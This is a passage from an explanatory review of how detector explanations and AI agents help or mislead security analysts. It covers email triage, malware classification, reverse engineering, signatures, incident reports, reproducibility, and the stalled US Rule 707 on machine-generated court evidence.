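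Bono calculated that analysts using the agent, which Microsoft sells, would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they skipped the ones it labelled harmless. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure was 3.1. Only 13% to 22% of the gain came from the verdicts and explanations, and the rest from skipping emails. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without it. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, the two groups had similar error rates (54% and 48%). The analysts saw verdicts and explanations together, so the experiment can't show which of the two misled them.

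Practitioners had worried about this kind of error. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 of them in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fifteen thought highlighted features would be helpful, though only three had seen them at work. One feared a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, but another didn't know anyone "who doesn't investigate before reacting". Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, while nine wanted to understand the attack, which calls for localisation or background information more than attribution.

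Withholding the verdict may make people less likely to follow a tool's mistakes. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who weren't security analysts classified network alerts with a tool that showed SHAP scores for and against each type of attack but recommended no answer. Their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they took 24% less time. However, the tool also chose which data to show, so the SHAP scores may explain only part of the improvement, and professional analysts might gain less. As another precaution, *EGAMA-RC* handles samples with unstable explanations separately from those with a confident verdict and a stable explanation.

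#### Where experts and detectors look

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which 38 experts and 72 novices classified 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. Players began with an empty sandbox report and lost a point for each section they opened, such as network traffic or file activity. Experts got 16.1 programs right on average and novices 13.7.

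The researchers also trained two detectors on 21,944 reports. The detectors got 17 and 16 of the same programs right, but SHAP showed that they used the reports differently from the experts. The most important section for both detectors was resources, which holds a program's icons, menus and other embedded data. The experts opened this section least often and preferred network traffic, processes and file activity.

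| Rank | Random forest | Neural network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | resources | resources | network traffic |
| 2 | services | sections of the file | processes |
| 3 | header | network traffic | file activity |
| 13 (last) | processes | processes | resources |

The rankings aren't strictly comparable, since SHAP measures effect on a score and the experts' ranking counts how often they opened each section. The resources section can also contain real clues, because malware often hides other programs there. But 96% of the experts who correctly classified one such sample had never opened it. A faithful explanation would direct many experts to a section they don't normally check, where they might find something new or waste their time.

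Aonzo and colleagues then retrained the detectors on the seven sections that experts used most and tested them on only the sections that the top five experts had opened. Each detector classified 5 of 13 programs correctly, while the experts classified all 13 correctly. The researchers filled the unopened sections with the most common values, which may have misled the detectors, so the result doesn't prove that the sections the experts opened are uninformative to a model.

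The game also showed that a wrong verdict can mislead players, especially novices. Five antivirus products had flagged a harmless disk-usage tool. Among players who looked at those results, 82% of the experts still recognised the tool as harmless, but only 32% of the novices did.

### Reverse engineering

When an analyst reverse-engineers a program, missed functions do more harm than wrongly marked ones. Help with finding and reading code seems to matter most to beginners. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 experts and 24 novices analysing two small programs. A language model doubled the rate at which novices understood the code, mainly by summarising functions, but they found hardly any improvement among experts.

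Highlights are also becoming less valuable because reading code is getting much faster. If an agent can read a whole program in minutes, a highlight saves little time. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same two programs, along with standard reverse-engineering tools. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the top human participants, to within one point out of seven.

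This may not work for large programs. The best agents jumped around the program collecting code and rarely reread it, so they depended on keeping it all in memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the decompiled code did not fit in a memory of one million tokens in 1.9% to 39.1% of cases, depending on the group of programs. A pointer can save both agents and people the most work on these large programs.

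### Signatures and malware tags

A signature is a pattern, such as a run of bytes, that should match one piece of malware and nothing harmless. It needs a part that distinguishes the malware, but that part doesn't have to be harmful. An odd string that a criminal left in every copy could work well, while an encryption routine from a public library would also match many legitimate programs.

Highlighted code can lead to a good signature even if it is harmless, and parts the highlight misses matter little because one pattern is enough. The serious mistake is choosing a pattern that also matches popular software, so analysts have to test each pattern on a large collection of benign files before using it. Signatures don't last long. One manager whom Mink and colleagues interviewed estimated that even the best last only 30 to 90 days, and that a learned model might last 90 days to six months.

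Explanations can also help analysts check the tags that sandboxes and security companies attach to malware, often without giving a reason. In 2021, Pirch, Warnecke and colleagues, in *TagVet*, presented a system that works in three steps:

1. It runs the tagged samples and records their actions.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the tags from these records.
3. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score every recorded action and detail, combines the scores for each tag across samples, and displays the highest.

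One sandbox tag was "Attempts to connect to unavailable TCP servers". The top results were attempts to open a connection, their failure, and the remote port number. These match the tag's meaning, so an analyst has good reason to trust it. Another tag, "cluster #17", was just the number of a group of similar samples. Its top results included a request for memory that a program can both write to and run code from. From this, an analyst can learn something about what the samples have in common, though some legitimate programs need such memory too.

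TagVet explains its own network rather than the tool that assigned the tag, which Pirch and colleagues call an inherent limitation. If the original tool used a byte pattern in the file, TagVet's explanation will describe a behaviour that only correlates with that pattern. A strange explanation could therefore mean either that the tag is wrong or that TagVet and the tool used different clues. Occasional mistakes of this kind are tolerable when vetting tags, because an analyst looks at patterns over many samples and can investigate the odd ones.

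### Takedown requests and incident reports

A takedown request asks a hosting company or domain registrar to disable a page. The recipient has to decide whether the page is phishing, so it matters little if the request mentions the form but misses the script. But if the page is harmless, the request could take a real business offline. A good request would include the exact URL, the time of the visit, a saved copy and the address that receives the passwords. The hosting company can check all of these, whereas a detector's score or heat map would give it little to verify.

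Missed parts matter much more in an incident report, because the report has to establish who was harmed. If the investigator of the fake bank page found only the login form, they would warn only the people who pressed its button. But the hidden script copies passwords as visitors type them, so anyone who typed a password without pressing the button is also at risk.

An incident report also has to distinguish what code can do from what it did. Finding a routine that encrypts files doesn't prove that it ran on a particular computer. Proving that requires logs or encrypted files from the computer. Descriptions of a routine's purpose need special care if a language model wrote them, because Karbab found far more unsupported claims about purpose than about constants and loops.

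### Repeating the result

A second investigator should be able to get the same result from the same file. Explainers that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, can highlight different parts on each run. Saving the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the highlight is still arbitrary if another seed would have produced a different one. Running the explainer many times with different seeds and reporting how often it marks each part is more informative.

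Model updates can make a finding hard to reproduce. By the time someone questions it, the vendor may have replaced the detector several times. To repeat the result, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, its threshold and the explainer's settings. A customer with only black-box access can save the output but not the model, so they may never be able to reproduce the highlight.

The input can change as well. A phisher can edit or delete a page within hours, or show the fake login form only to visitors from one country and a harmless page to everyone else. An investigator who opens the URL later, or from another place, may not see the fake form. A saved copy should include the HTML, the scripts and a screenshot, with the time, browser and location of the visit. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, lets others confirm that nobody has altered the copy since it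 was hashed, but it doesn't prove that every victim saw the same page.

The same malware sample can behave differently on different computers or at different times. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023) studies this variation using data from 5.6 million machines. Two sandbox runs can therefore produce different results even if both are accurate. The bytes of a saved file don't change, so a claim about code at a particular address is easier to reproduce than a claim about behaviour, unless the program downloads the harmful code later.

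Even a perfectly repeatable highlight can still mark a harmless header.

### Machine-generated evidence in court

As of early December 2026, US federal courts have no special rule for evidence produced by AI. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have created one, but the judiciary sent it back for further study.

The existing rules cover expert witnesses reasonably well. Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on a detector has to show that the method is probably reliable. But a party can also present a detector's output without an expert. It can authenticate the output with evidence that the system produces accurate results, under Rule 901(b)(9), or with a certificate, under Rule 902(13). Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that meeting either rule doesn't establish reliability by the standard that applies to experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin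 on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's extreme example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Rule 707 would have applied the standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments during the public comment period, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and a few thought a rule was premature. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that the current rules already allow this.

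In May 2026 the advisory committee rewrote the proposal instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only AI. It requires a party to notify the other side and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In June the committee above it also declined to act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee planned to consult technical experts in October, but by early November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

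Other jurisdictions are also undecided. Bellin reports that US states have failed to agree on a solution. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

The notes to the revised Rule 707 have no legal force, but they suggest that a judge might ask whether anyone has tested a detector in similar circumstances, whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated it, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the notes advise courts to reject the evidence in most cases, though studies showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation.

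Most such studies of malware and phishing detectors test verdicts on whole files or pages. A low false-positive rate may support the claim that a file is malicious, but not the claim that a highlighted function steals passwords. Supporting the second claim would require testing localisation on similar malware, with independent ground truth.

An investigator can probably avoid much of this difficulty by testifying about the part itself. An expert who has read the function and watched it run can describe what it does, and needs the detector's output only to explain why they looked there. In a criminal case, the person who testifies may also need to have done the analysis. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by presenting another analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that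 lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on another analyst's report without disclosing it, and that most seem to think the expert may not.
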